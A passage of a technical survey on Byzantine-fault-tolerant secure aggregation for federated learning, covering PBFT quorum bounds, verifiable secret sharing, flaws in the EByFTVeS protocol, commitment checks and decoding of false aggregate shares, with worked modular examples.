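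If dealers sign their commitments, participants can compare the lists they received, and two different lists signed by the same dealer prove that it equivocated. But signatures don't ensure that all participants exclude that dealer. Participant 3 may see the proof before adding up its shares, while participant 2 sees it only after adding up its own, so the two would add shares from different sets of dealers. Participants can use BFT consensus to agree on both each dealer's commitments and which dealers' shares to add.

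### Why agreement takes 3f + 1 participants

The best-known protocol of this kind is PBFT, which was designed for networks like the internet. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which introduced it, gives a short argument for the minimum number of participants. If up to f of the n participants are Byzantine, f may never reply, so the others must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f. But the f that have not replied may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies may come from Byzantine participants. The honest replies are sure to outnumber the Byzantine ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n ≥ 3f + 1.

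With n = 3f + 1, a decision takes the votes of 2f + 1 participants, called a quorum. Any two quorums have at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members in common. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and an honest participant never votes for two conflicting proposals. Two conflicting proposals therefore cannot both win. With four participants and f = 1, a quorum has three members and any two quorums share at least two. With three participants this breaks down. If two votes are enough, participants 1 and 2 can decide one thing and participants 2 and 3 another, with a Byzantine participant 2 voting for both. If all three votes are necessary, one silent participant can block every decision.

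A quorum of 2f + 1 is too small if n is larger than 3f + 1. With six participants, the protocol still tolerates only one Byzantine member, but two quorums of three need not overlap. The quorum has to be the smallest whole number above (n + f)/2, which is four here. Castro and Liskov avoid the issue by setting n to exactly 3f + 1, because extra members slow the protocol down without letting it tolerate more faults. Li and colleagues allow any n with f ≤ (n − 1)/3 in EByFTVeS, but their pseudocode keeps the quorum at 2f + 1 and their proof assumes n = 3f + 1. If six hospitals followed the pseudocode literally, a Byzantine leader could vote for one proposal with hospitals 2 and 3 and for a different one with hospitals 4 and 5, and both proposals would pass.

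The bound also assumes that participants fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each machine have its own administrator and root password and run a different implementation of the software and operating system. If all participants in federated learning install the same training package, an attacker who finds one flaw in it could take over more than f of them at once.

### The phases of PBFT

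PBFT keeps several copies of a service, such as a file system, in step by making every copy execute the same requests in the same order. One participant, the primary, proposes the order. The period during which it does so is called a view, and the role passes to the next participant when the view changes. A request goes through three phases:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number and announces it to the others together with a digest, a short hash that identifies the request's exact content. A participant accepts the announcement only if it has not already accepted a different digest for the same view and sequence number.
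2. **Prepare.** Each participant that accepts tells all the others. A participant is "prepared" once it holds the request, the primary's announcement and 2f matching prepare messages, so that 2f + 1 participants, including the primary, support the request.
3. **Commit.** A prepared participant sends a commit message to everyone. On receiving 2f + 1 matching commit messages, which may include its own, a participant commits the request and executes it after all requests with lower sequence numbers.

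The prepare phase prevents a primary from getting two different requests prepared under the same sequence number. Each request would need its own quorum, and any two quorums share at least one honest participant, who would not support both.

The commit phase is necessary because the primary may fail. A prepared participant has proof that no competing request can succeed in the current view, but it may be the only one with that proof. If it executed the request immediately and its messages were then delayed, the next primary could give the same sequence number to a different request. Waiting for 2f + 1 commit messages prevents this, since at least f + 1 of the senders are honest participants that were prepared.

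If participants suspect the primary, usually because a timer has run out, they broadcast view-change messages that include proof of the requests they have prepared. The new primary needs 2f + 1 of these messages before it can start. Any such set includes a message from at least one of the f + 1 honest participants that prepared a committed request, so the new primary learns of the request and must propose it again under its old number.

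Castro and Liskov contrast PBFT with the earlier systems Rampart and SecureRing, which relied on deadlines for correctness. An attacker could slow down honest machines, which is usually easier than breaking into them, until the others classed them as faulty and expelled them. Despite PBFT's extra messages, a file system replicated with it was only 3 per cent slower in their own test than a standard unreplicated one. That result does not apply to model updates, whose messages are much larger.

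PBFT does not keep requests secret. Every copy of the service needs to read them, so a single Byzantine participant can leak everything. Castro and Liskov mentioned secret sharing as a possible remedy and planned to investigate it.

### How EByFTVeS puts shares in order

In ordinary PBFT, a user of the service sends its request to the primary. Li and colleagues consider this unworkable for distributed learning, where every participant has its own contribution to submit. They add a phase called pre-propose, in which participants tell the primary which contributions they have received. Sharing then works as follows:

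1. The dealer encrypts each share with its recipient's public key. It packs all n encrypted shares and the commitments into one request and sends this to every participant.
2. Each participant collects requests. When it has them from more than two-thirds of the participants, it sends its collection to the primary in a pre-propose message.
3. The primary waits for more than 2f collections and makes a batch of the requests that appear in more than f of them. At least one honest participant has therefore received each request in the batch.
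4. The primary sends everyone a digest of the batch and the collections it was made from. Each participant repeats the calculation, so it can detect a primary that has left out a request or slipped one in.
5. The participants run the prepare and commit phases and then process the batch. EByFTVeS also lets a participant that has received f + 1 matching commit messages send its own, since at least one of them must come from an honest participant.

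In the example where dealer 1 uses two polynomials, suppose the primary receives collections from participants 2, 3 and 4. The version based on 40 + 14z appears in two of them, which is more than f = 1, and the other version appears in only one. The batch therefore contains only the version based on 40 + 14z. Participant 2 receives the batch like everyone else, decrypts its share and checks that share against the agreed commitments.

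Two versions from the same dealer cannot both get into a batch made from 2f + 1 collections, because each would have to appear in f + 1 of them. A Byzantine primary might get both in by using more collections. All honest participants would then see the same two versions. The published pseudocode has no rule for this case, so an implementation would need to add one, such as discarding that dealer.

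Each training round r uses three sequence numbers. Participants send their shares and commitments under 3r, the results of their checks under 3r + 1, and their aggregate shares under 3r + 2. They process the numbers in order, so the shares are fixed before anyone publishes an aggregate share, and a dealer cannot tailor late shares to what the others have sent. The pseudocode stores only one request per sender under each number, so a participant must put its check results for all dealers into a single message.

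Li and colleagues prove two properties of the consensus protocol, validity and liveness. Validity means that all honest participants agree on the sequence numbers of the requests they commit. The proof uses the overlap of two quorums within one view and PBFT's view change across views. Liveness means that once the network has stabilised, every training round can continue despite up to f faulty participants. If the primary is Byzantine, the others time out and replace it, and they reach an honest one after at most f replacements.

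However, a round can proceed without an honest dealer's update. The liveness proof assumes that every honest participant's collection will include every honest dealer's request, but participants send their collections as soon as they have requests from two-thirds of the group. With four participants, three requests are enough. A hospital whose connection is always the slowest could therefore miss every round, even if Byzantine participants with faster connections are included each time.

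The loss can be larger in bigger groups. With 40 participants and f = 13, the primary combines 27 collections of at least 27 requests each, or at least 729 entries. A request that misses the batch can appear in at most 13 collections. If only 14 requests made the batch, the collections could hold at most 14 · 27 + 26 · 13 = 716 entries, so at least 15 must make it. An attacker that controls message delays, as Li and colleagues allow, could bring the number down to 15. Up to 13 of those could come from Byzantine dealers, leaving only two honest updates in the average. These dealers could then subtract their own updates to learn the sum of the two honest ones. This worst-case count is based on the published rules, and Li and colleagues did not test it. Participants could reduce the risk by waiting for a fixed time before they send their collections, but this would slow each round.

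### How many confirmations a dealer needs

Consensus gives all participants the same encrypted shares, but each can decrypt and check only its own. Dealer 1 could publish valid commitments but encrypt a correct share for participant 2 and random numbers for participants 3 and 4. Each participant therefore publishes a confirmation for every dealer whose share passes the check, and the group needs a rule for how many confirmations are enough.

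Recovering a secret takes t + 1 valid shares, and the group cannot count on Byzantine participants to provide any. If a dealer has c confirmations, up to f of them may be false, which leaves at least c − f honest participants with valid shares. The requirement is therefore

c − f ≥ t + 1, or c ≥ t + f + 1.

With t = f, this means 2f + 1 confirmations, which guarantee that at least f + 1 honest participants hold valid shares. With only f + 1 confirmations, there may be just one such participant.

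| n | f = t | Confirmations | Honest holders guaranteed | Shares needed for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 13 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 40 | 13 | 27 | 14 | 14 |

In Algorithm 5, the pseudocode for a complete round of EByFTVeS, participants start adding shares after t + 1 confirmations. When t = f, this is f + 1, which is too few. In the example, dealer 1 can confirm its own shares and participant 2 will honestly confirm the share it received, giving the dealer the two confirmations it needs. Participants 3 and 4 then have no valid share to add. Nobody can compute the correct sum without dealer 1's help, so dealer 1 can decide late in the round whether the round succeeds.

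Recovery needs t + 1 honest holders, but up to f confirmations may come from faulty participants, so waiting for t + 1 confirmations can leave the group f honest holders short, whatever the value of t. Waiting for t + f + 1 confirmations fixes this. Since f participants may never answer, the group cannot wait for more than n − f, so t + f + 1 must not exceed n − f. With n = 3f + 1, this gives t ≤ f. Privacy against f colluding participants requires t ≥ f, so t = f is the only value that satisfies both conditions.

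*Byzantine fault tolerance with verifiable secret sharing at constant overhead*, a patent on combining VSS with PBFT-style protocols, calls the same goal "completion". At the end of the sharing phase, enough non-faulty participants must hold valid shares to recover one consistent secret. The patent requires f + 1 shares for recovery, which corresponds to t = f.

Even 2f + 1 confirmations per dealer can be too few to recover a sum of updates. Take seven participants with f = t = 2, where dealers 1 and 2 are Byzantine. Dealer 1 sends bad shares to participants 3 and 4, and dealer 2 sends bad shares to participants 5 and 6. Each dealer still gets five confirmations, two from the Byzantine pair and three from honest participants. But participant 7 is the only honest participant with valid shares from both dealers, and recovering the sum requires three complete aggregate shares. Requiring 2f +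 1 confirmations guarantees that each dealer has f + 1 honest participants with valid shares, but not that they are the same participants for every dealer. This problem does not arise with f = 1, because a single Byzantine dealer can deprive only one of the three honest participants.

### Complaints and share recovery

In EByFTVeS, participants publish only successful checks, so the others cannot tell whether a missing confirmation means a bad share, a slow connection or a refusal to cooperate. A participant with a bad share could instead publish a complaint with evidence. The encrypted share is already on the agreed list, so the participant can publish the decrypted share with a proof that it was decrypted correctly, as in NoV. Everyone can then check the share against the agreed commitments and reach the same verdict without a server.

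A false complaint fails this test. Chen and Lindell point out in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* that, with an honest majority, a protocol can guarantee that a corrupted recipient cannot stop an honest dealer from sharing its value. Every group with n ≥ 3f + 1 has such a majority.

Complaints can still arrive too late, because participants cannot wait for more than n − f reports, and up to f honest participants with bad shares may not have reported by then. If a late complaint proves that a dealer cheated, the others can remove that dealer and compute new aggregate shares. The difference between the old and new sums reveals only the cheating dealer's update, but the extra consensus step delays the round.

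The alternative is to keep the dealer and give the missing shares to the participants that lack them. Basu, Malkhi and colleagues (2019) address this in *Efficient verifiable secret sharing with share recovery in BFT protocols*. Castro and Liskov's replication protected the integrity of data but not its privacy, so Basu and colleagues proposed giving each replica a share of the data instead of a full copy. A machine that missed its share cannot copy one from another machine, as it could copy data in ordinary replication, because every machine should hold a different share. If it collected t + 1 of the others' shares, it would learn the secret.

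The other participants can use a second polynomial to help a participant recover a missing share. Suppose participant 4 lacks its share of 12 + 30z, which should be 31, with all values modulo 101. The others need a random polynomial R of degree t with R(4) = 0, for example R(z) = 20(z − 4). Participant 1 adds R(1) = 41 to its share of 42 and sends participant 4 the result, 83. Participant 2 adds R(2) = 61 to its share of 72 and sends 32. Participant 4 draws a line through the points (1, 83) and (2, 32) and finds its missing share, 31, at 4. At 0 the line gives 33 instead of the secret, 12. Since R is random everywhere except at 4, participant 4 learns nothing beyond its own share.

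The dealer can supply R in its original request, with encrypted shares of it and a separate list of commitments. Anyone can check that R(4) = 0 by applying Feldman's formula to these commitments for participant 4, which must give g⁰ = 1. Participants confirm the dealer only if their shares of both polynomials pass. If 2f + 1 of them confirm, at least f + 1 are honest and can help, and participant 4 can check each value it receives against the product of the two lists of commitments. In the example with seven participants, all five honest ones would then have complete aggregate shares. The dealer has to do more work because any participant might lose its share, and preparing a separate polynomial for each one multiplies the number of polynomials by about n.

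Publicly verifiable secret sharing would remove the need for confirmations. The dealer attaches a proof that every encrypted share is correct, and anyone can check all the shares from the agreed list. Das, Xiang and colleagues report in *Verifiable Secret Sharing Simplified* that many existing VSS protocols are not publicly verifiable and that many do not terminate properly in asynchronous networks. For model updates, the proof would have to cover n shares of each of the d parameters.

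Encrypting the shares also makes them easier to distribute, because participants can store and forward pieces of ciphertext without learning anything. In *Asynchronous Verifiable Secret Sharing with Optimal Resilience and Linear Amortized Overhead*, Kate, Miller and Yurek (2019) use this idea, which they call encrypt-and-disperse, to build hbAVSS. The protocol tolerates f < n/3 Byzantine participants, and its communication overhead per secret grows linearly with n, even in the worst case. Earlier protocols with linear overhead either required f < n/4 or fell back to quadratic growth when the network was slow or participants misbehaved.

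### Random coordinators instead of consensus

Consensus protocols that don't use randomness make progress only when messages arrive reasonably promptly. *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) avoids consensus altogether. Its protocol divides the work between n participants, who train the model, and a much smaller group of A servers, called aggregators. The paper assumes an asynchronous network in which up to f aggregators may be Byzantine, with A ≥ 3f + 1. Participants may drop out but never lie. Honest aggregators may be curious about the data they handle, but they do not collude.

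At the start of each round, a public shuffling rule that uses the round number divides the participants into separate clusters. Each cluster has one aggregator as its coordinator. A round then works as follows:

1. The participant computes its update, adds a little random noise for differential privacy and hides the result behind a mask. The mask is derived from a short secret vector of a few hundred numbers. The participant splits this vector into one share per aggregator, encrypts the shares and sends everything to its coordinator.
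2. The coordinator waits for updates from its cluster and selects a fixed number, ρ, of them. It favours participants that it has included least often, so that fast ones do not dominate the model.
3. The coordinator passes the encrypted shares to the other aggregators. Each adds the shares from the selected participants and returns the sum. With A − f of these sums the coordinator can remove the combined mask, which reveals the total for the cluster but no individual update.
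4. The aggregators exchange their cluster totals, and each averages the totals it has from A − f aggregators. It then collects signatures from the others to prove to participants that it computed the new model correctly.

A Byzantine coordinator could still equivocate by requesting totals for two sets of participants that differ by one member, then subtract one total from the other to obtain that member's update. Overlapping quorums prevent this, as they do in PBFT. With four aggregators and f = 1, removing a combined mask takes three sums, at least two of which come from honest aggregators. Each honest aggregator provides a sum for only one set per cluster and round. Unmasking two sets would therefore take at least four honest aggregators, and there are only three.

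The aggregators do not have to agree on one model. Each may have received a different selection of cluster totals, so their models can differ slightly after a round. Reshuffling mixes the participants' contributions over time and prevents a Byzantine coordinator from ignoring the same participants in every round. Del Pozzo and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that federated learning can converge without strict consensus. Their convergence argument requires the loss function to be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss generally does not have this shape, so the evidence for such models comes from experiments.

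One experiment tested the selection rule with 1,500 participants who trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Fast participants had only the digits 0 to 4, and slow participants had only 5 to 9. Without the rule, accuracy levelled off at 50 per cent because the model hardly learned from the slow group. With the rule, accuracy fluctuated between 80 and 95 per cent. The experiment used no privacy noise and only a single aggregator, so it did not measure tolerance of Byzantine aggregators.

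Other runs varied the number of aggregators and the privacy budget ε, where a smaller value means stronger privacy and more noise. With ρ = 64, a single aggregator reached 80 per cent accuracy within 300 rounds even at ε = 3. Four aggregators, enough to tolerate one fault, needed ε of at least 5. FLDP, the single-server protocol Del Pozzo and colleagues used for comparison, never reached 80 per cent in this setting. More aggregators mean more and smaller clusters, so tolerating more faults requires more noise and slows training. Another version of the paper adds a test in which one, two or three aggregators stopped working after round 10, and the final accuracy of the others did not fall.

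The design suits a service with many phones and a few servers run by different organisations, provided the participants are honest. Honest dealers do not equivocate, so the design does not have to handle a dealer that sends out two polynomials. It also has no defence against participants that submit poisoned updates. A group of hospitals or banks that cannot rule out a dishonest member still needs agreement on every dealer's commitments, which requires a network that delivers messages quickly enough for consensus to make progress.

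## How the average is recovered

Once the participants agree on a list of accepted dealers, they hold shares of every listed dealer's update. To get the average, they can recover each update and average the results, or add the shares first and recover only the sum. Both methods give the same average, but only the second keeps the individual updates private.

### Recovering first or adding first

In Algorithm 1, Li and colleagues' baseline, each dealer publishes all n of its shares unencrypted. Every participant checks the shares against the dealer's commitments and interpolates the dealer's update once it has t + 1 valid shares. When it has recovered n − f updates, it averages them. In Algorithm 5, their EByFTVeS procedure, each participant adds up the shares it has received and publishes only the total, its aggregate share. The participants then interpolate the sum of the updates from t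 + 1 aggregate shares.

Adding the shares before interpolating gives the same result as interpolating first, because adding shares adds the secrets. It also requires only one interpolation per parameter, instead of one per dealer for each parameter. Interpolation multiplies each participant j's share by a coefficient λⱼ and sums the results, where λⱼ is the product of k/(k − j) over all other participants k whose shares are used. The coefficients depend only on whose shares are used, so a participant can compute them once and use them for all d parameters.

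If the participants recover each update before combining them, they can see all the updates and combine them by any rule they like, such as taking the median or discarding outliers. Adding the shares first works only for sums and weighted sums, because the median of several shares is not a share of the median. Recovering first also means that every share comes directly from a dealer, with commitments to check it against. An aggregate share is a new message that its holder computes alone, and a Byzantine participant can falsify it.

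Publishing the aggregate shares reveals nothing beyond the sum. If t participants collude, they can add their own shares to get t points of the summed polynomial P, and the published sum gives them P(0). These t + 1 points fix P, so the colluders can already calculate everyone else's aggregate share. The sum may still reveal something about the updates in it, but no recovery method can prevent that.

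### A round worked by hand

The following round has n = 4, f = 1 and t = 1. Updates and shares are integers modulo 11. The updates start as whole numbers, so they need no scaling factor. The round uses Feldman commitments, computed modulo 23 with g = 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. These numbers are far too small to be secure, but readers can check every step on paper.

| Dealer | Update | Polynomial | Share for 1 | Share for 2 | Share for 3 | Share for 4 | Commitments |
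|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 3z | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 4 and 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 5z | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 and 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 + 7z | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 and 13 |
| 4 | −1 | 10 + 4z | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 12 and 16 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 + 8z | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 16 and 3 |

Participant 2 first checks its share from dealer 1, which is 8. The left side of Feldman's equation is 2⁸ = 3 and the right side is 4 · 8² = 3, both modulo 23, so participant 2 accepts the share. If dealer 1 had sent 7, the left side would have been 2⁷ = 13 and participant 2 would have rejected it.

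After all the checks have succeeded, each participant adds its column and publishes the total. The four aggregate shares are 1, 9, 6 and 3. Participants 1 and 3 are enough to recover the sum. Their coefficients are λ₁ = 3/(3 − 1) = 7 and λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) = 5 modulo 11, so the sum is

7 · 1 + 5 · 6 = 37 = 4 (mod 11).

Dividing by the four accepted dealers gives 1, the average of 2, 1, 2 and −1.

### One list of dealers for everyone

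Participants recover a wrong sum if they add shares from different sets of dealers. If one participant leaves out a dealer's share, the error is the missing share times that participant's coefficient λⱼ.

*Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) quotes a theorem that any t shares are independent of one another and uniformly distributed from 0 to p − 1. If one participant's total is missing a single dealer's share, each of the d recovered parameters therefore has its own random error modulo p. With a realistic prime, this error is usually far larger than any honest update, so the omission can turn the whole recovered model into noise.

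In Algorithm 1, a disagreement about the list does less damage. Two participants that average different sets of n − f updates get different models, but each model is the correct average of the set its participant used.

EByFTVeS publishes the results of the share checks in one agreed batch, so honest participants arrive at the same list of dealers if they all apply the same acceptance rule. In BREA, the server chooses the dealers and broadcasts the list. So and colleagues suggest agreeing on a minimum length in advance, so that honest participants can refuse to answer if the server names too few dealers, or only one. A minimum length alone would not stop a dishonest server from sending two long lists that differ by one dealer and subtracting the sums. Participants should therefore publish only one aggregate share per round, unless they have proof that a dealer cheated and must remove that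 dealer.

### How high the threshold can be

Two conditions from the earlier sections limit the threshold t + 1. The f Byzantine participants must not be able to recover an honest update by pooling their shares, and the n − f honest participants must be able to recover the sum without them. Together these conditions give

f + 1 ≤ t + 1 ≤ n − f.

If D honest participants may also drop out, the upper limit on the threshold falls to n − f − D. In the worked round without dropouts, the threshold could be two or three, because a threshold of one would make every share equal the update itself and a threshold of four would let any participant stop the round by staying silent.

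BREA's experiments fall outside this range. With f = 12 and t = 7, the Byzantine participants could pool their shares and read every honest participant's update. The privacy proof does not cover this case because it assumes that at most t participants collude, a limit set separately from the number of Byzantine participants. A group of hospitals would have trouble justifying that separation, since a participant willing to corrupt the model may also be willing to collude.

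Setting the threshold above the minimum protects against honest but curious participants who join the coalition. With n = 40, f = 5 and D = 5, the threshold can be as high as 30, and 29 colluders would then learn nothing. However, recovery would need a correct aggregate share from every honest participant that had not dropped out. *DisAgg* (2026), in which a smaller group of aggregators holds the shares, separately specifies how many colluding aggregators learn nothing and how many can recover the sum. The first number must be smaller than the second, but they can differ by more than one.

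Other parts of a protocol can narrow the range. For example, when n = 3f + 1, the number of confirmations a dealer needs leaves only t = f, as shown earlier. High thresholds also cause difficulty in distributed key generation, a related task in which several machines jointly create a secret key. Das, Xiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Practical Asynchronous High-threshold Distributed Key Generation and Distributed Polynomial Sampling* that existing protocols for asynchronous networks are inefficient when the threshold exceeds one-third of the machines.

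### Checking aggregate shares against the commitments

The dealers' commitments also make it possible to check aggregate shares. Let Cᵢ,ₖ be dealer i's commitment to the coefficient of zᵏ. Multiplying these values over all accepted dealers adds the exponents, so the product

Cₖ = C₁,ₖ · C₂,ₖ · … · Cₙ,ₖ

is a commitment to the corresponding coefficient of the summed polynomial. (If the list is shorter, the product covers only the dealers on it.) Anyone can compute these products from the agreed commitments and apply Feldman's test to the aggregate share Sⱼ that participant j publishes:

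g^Sⱼ = C₀ · C₁^j · C₂^(j²) · … · Cₜ^(jᵗ).

In the worked round the products are 16 and 3. Suppose participant 3 publishes 7 instead of 6. Without the check, participants 1 and 3 recover 7 · 1 + 5 · 7 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11 and represents −2, so the average becomes −0.5 instead of 1. The check exposes the false share because the left side is 2⁷ = 13 and the right side is 16 · 3³ = 18. The correct share, 6, passes because 2⁶ = 18.

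Participants then discard every aggregate share that fails and interpolate from any t + 1 that pass. With Feldman's commitments, only one value can pass for each participant, so all honest participants recover the same sum whichever shares they use. They need t + 1 correct aggregate shares, and therefore

n ≥ D + f + t + 1.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) uses the same property to check a server's arithmetic. If participants publish g^x and g^y, anyone can confirm a claimed sum a by testing whether g^a equals g^x · g^y. Checking a claimed product x · y also requires a bilinear pairing, which combines two commitments into a value that depends on the product of the committed numbers. Aggregate shares are relatively easy to check because they are sums and need no pairing.

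NoV, the single-server protocol with Pedersen's commitments, usually checks the recovered sum instead of each aggregate share. Each participant sends two totals, one of its ordinary shares and one of its blinding shares. The server uses these to recover the sum of the updates, X, and the sum of the blinding numbers, R. It then tests whether g^X · h^R equals the product of the dealers' commitments to their constant terms. If this test succeeds, the sum is correct and the server needs no further tests. In the worked round, which uses Feldman's commitments and no blinding, the false sum 9 gives 2⁹ = 6 instead of the expected 16.

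If the sum fails, the server finds and expels the dealer or participant at fault, as described earlier. In Xing and colleagues' scheme, the server then sends out a shorter list of dealers, and the participants add their shares again. They need to do this if a dealer cheated, because honest participants may lack a valid share from that dealer. If a participant lied only about its aggregate share, the server could ignore that share and recover the original sum from t + 1 others.

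Vector commitments such as those in ByzSecAgg can be multiplied in the same way. One equation could then check an aggregate share for a whole sub-vector of parameters, although ByzSecAgg uses error correction at this step.

### The missing check in EByFTVeS

Algorithm 5 calls the verification function only once, when a participant decrypts a share from a dealer. Later, each participant waits until t others have published their aggregate shares, combines these with its own and interpolates. As printed, the algorithm does not check the published aggregate shares against any commitments and has no error-correction step.

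Each participant includes its own share, so a single false share can also give different participants different results. For example, if participant 3 publishes a false share of 7 in the worked round, each of the others combines it with its own aggregate share and may recover a different average.

| Participant | Own aggregate share | Recovered sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
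| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | −0.75 |

Three honest participants would start the next round with three different, incorrect models. Li and colleagues state in their proof of consistency that consensus in the final step prevents malicious participants from giving different aggregation results to different participants. Consensus ensures that everyone sees the same 7, but it can't be used to detect that 7 is wrong, and each participant interpolates from a different pair of shares.

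The attacker can also choose the error. If a participant multiplies the attacker's share by λ, adding Δ/λ to that share changes the recovered sum by exactly Δ. In the example, participant 3 wants to lower participant 1's sum by 6, from 4 to −2. Since λ₃ = 5, it adds −6/5, which is 1 modulo 11, to its share. It can do this separately for each of the d parameters, moving a chosen victim's model in any direction by any amount. It only needs to know which shares the victim will combine. Tests that exclude poisoned updates do not help, because the attacker's own update can be honest.

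This attack is inferred from the pseudocode. Li and colleagues' experiments compare ordinary federated averaging with their own poisoning attack, with and without EByFTVeS. In that attack, a malicious dealer shares a harmful update, so the experiments do not test how the protocol handles false aggregate shares.

The agreed list already contains everything needed for the repair. Each participant multiplies the commitments of the accepted dealers, runs the existing verification function on every published aggregate share, and interpolates from t + 1 shares that pass.

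### Correcting false shares by decoding

The participants can also correct false aggregate shares without using commitments. A Reed–Solomon code stores data as the values of a polynomial at more points than are needed to determine it, and the extra points let a decoder find and repair errors. Shamir's shares have the same structure, since the n aggregate shares are values of a polynomial of degree at most t. The decoder can therefore treat false shares as errors and missing shares as erasures.

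The decoder looks for a polynomial of degree at most t that passes through all but at most f of the shares received. The correct polynomial always qualifies. Suppose that r shares have arrived and a second polynomial also qualifies. Each of the two misses at most f shares, so they agree on at least r − 2f. Two different polynomials of degree at most t can agree at no more than t points. If r − 2f ≥ t + 1, the second polynomial must therefore be the same as the first. With D dropouts, r = n − D, and the condition becomes

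n ≥ D + 2f + t + 1.

So and colleagues derive the same bound for BREA from a standard theorem about Reed–Solomon codes. The bound requires two more participants for each false share and one more for each missing share. The bound in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) includes the same terms for false and missing shares, although the paper's polynomials have a higher degree.

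In the worked round, n = 4 is just enough without dropouts. Participants 1 to 4 publish the values 1, 9, 7 and 3, respectively. The line 4 + 8z passes through the values from participants 1, 2 and 4, and no other line passes through three of the four points. The decoder therefore identifies participant 3's value as false and recovers the correct sum, 4.

If participant 4 drops out, only the values 1, 9 and 7 remain. No line passes through all three points, so the others know that one value is false. They cannot tell which, because each pair gives a different sum: 4 for participants 1 and 2, −2 for participants 1 and 3, and 2 for participants 2 and 3. In general, decoding can detect errors if n ≥ D + f + t + 1, but correcting them takes f more participants. Commitments show which shares are false, so they make correction possible with the smaller number.

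A participant cannot know whether a missing share is late or will never arrive. *A Survey on Perfectly-Secure Verifiable Secret-Sharing* (2021) describes a method for asynchronous networks called online error correction. The recipient tries to decode each time a new share arrives, and stops when a polynomial of degree at most t passes through at least t + f + 1 of the shares it has. At most f of these are false, so at least t + 1 are correct, which is enough to determine the right polynomial. In the worked round, a participant waits for three values on one line. If 1, 9 and 7 arrive first, it keeps waiting until it receives the 3 from participant 4, which lies on a line with two of them.

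Efficient decoding algorithms avoid trying every possible polynomial, which would take too long in large groups. According to So and colleagues, decoding one parameter takes on the order of n log²n log log n steps, and BREA's server decodes every parameter. The recipient can instead decode only once, because a participant that sends a false value in any of its d entries can be excluded entirely. After the aggregate shares are fixed, the recipient draws d random numbers and uses them as weights to combine the entries of each aggregate share into one number. It then decodes these n numbers. A false aggregate share produces a false number except with probability 1/p, so this decoding almost certainly identifies every participant that sent a false share. Ordinary interpolation from the other shares then recovers all d sums. This shortcut follows from the algebra and is not part of BREA.

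### Choosing between commitments and decoding

The table shows how many honest participants can drop out before each method fails, assuming all the others hold valid shares from every accepted dealer.

| n | f | t | Dropouts tolerated with commitments | Dropouts tolerated with decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 12 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| 40 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Decoding always needs f more shares than the commitment check. This matters most when n = 3f + 1 and t = f, as in a group that tolerates as many Byzantine participants as consensus allows. Decoding then needs an aggregate share from every honest participant, so one lost connection can hold up the round, while the commitment check still works after f honest participants have dropped out. The second row shows the settings from BREA's experiments. With those settings, BREA as a whole tolerates only one dropout, because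 decoding the distances between updates takes more shares.

Decoding has the advantage of not relying on the discrete logarithm problem. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) combines error correction with a form of VSS that is secure against unlimited computing power. Its dealers therefore do not need to publish powers of g, which an observer could compare with a table of likely model weights. The VSS requires n > 3f, and each participant's communication for sharing grows with dn², compared with dn in BREA.

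Decoding cannot replace the earlier check on the dealers' shares. If a dealer sends bad shares to several honest participants, their aggregate shares will be wrong even though they added correctly. Each wrong aggregate share counts as an error in decoding, and together with the false shares sent by Byzantine participants, the total may exceed f.

ByzSecAgg also relies on decoding, but it packs K sub-vectors of the update into each polynomial, which raises the number of aggregate shares needed from t + 1 + 2f to K + t + 2f. In the earlier setting with n = 1,000, f = t = 100 and K = 200, the server needs 500 aggregate shares instead of 301. Each share is 1/200 the length of an update, so the 500 shares have the combined length of 2.5 updates, compared with 301 updates in BREA.

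### Weighted averages

Federated averaging gives participant i the weight mᵢ/m, its fraction of all training examples. The scheme by So and colleagues starts from the same weighting but then assumes that all participants hold the same number of examples, which is not true of hospitals of different sizes.

Public weights are easy to include. As Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *Giskard*, note, participants can add Shamir shares and multiply them by public constants without communicating. Participant j multiplies its share from each dealer i by mᵢ and publishes

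Sⱼ = m₁P₁(j) + … + mₙPₙ(j).

These values are shares of the weighted sum m₁s₁ + … + mₙsₙ, and dividing the recovered sum by m gives the weighted average. The participants check the shares by raising each dealer's commitments to the power mᵢ before multiplying them together.

Suppose dealer 4 in the worked round has two training examples and the others have one each. The weighted sum is 2 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 3. Participant 1 publishes 5 + 6 + 9 + 2 · 3 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. Participant 3 still publishes 6 because its share from dealer 4 is 0. They recover 7 · 4 + 5 · 6 = 58, which is 3 modulo 11. Dividing by the five examples gives an average of 0.6.

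Weighting each update by its number of records makes the sum larger, so the prime p must be larger too. To avoid wraparound, p must now satisfy mqR < (p − 1)/2, where the total number of records m replaces the number of participants n. For 40 hospitals with 10,000 records each, q = 1,000 and R = 1, the prime must exceed about 800 million, compared with 80,001 for an unweighted sum.

A participant that wants to keep the size of its dataset secret can multiply its update by mᵢ before sharing it, and share mᵢ as another secret. The group then recovers the weighted sum and the total m, and divides the sum by m. However, hiding the size makes it easier to lie about. A dealer that claims ten times as many records as it has gains ten times the influence. The others can question or cap such a claim if the weights are public, but if they are hidden, the dealer would have to prove that its number is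 within an agreed limit.

### Dividing by the number of accepted dealers

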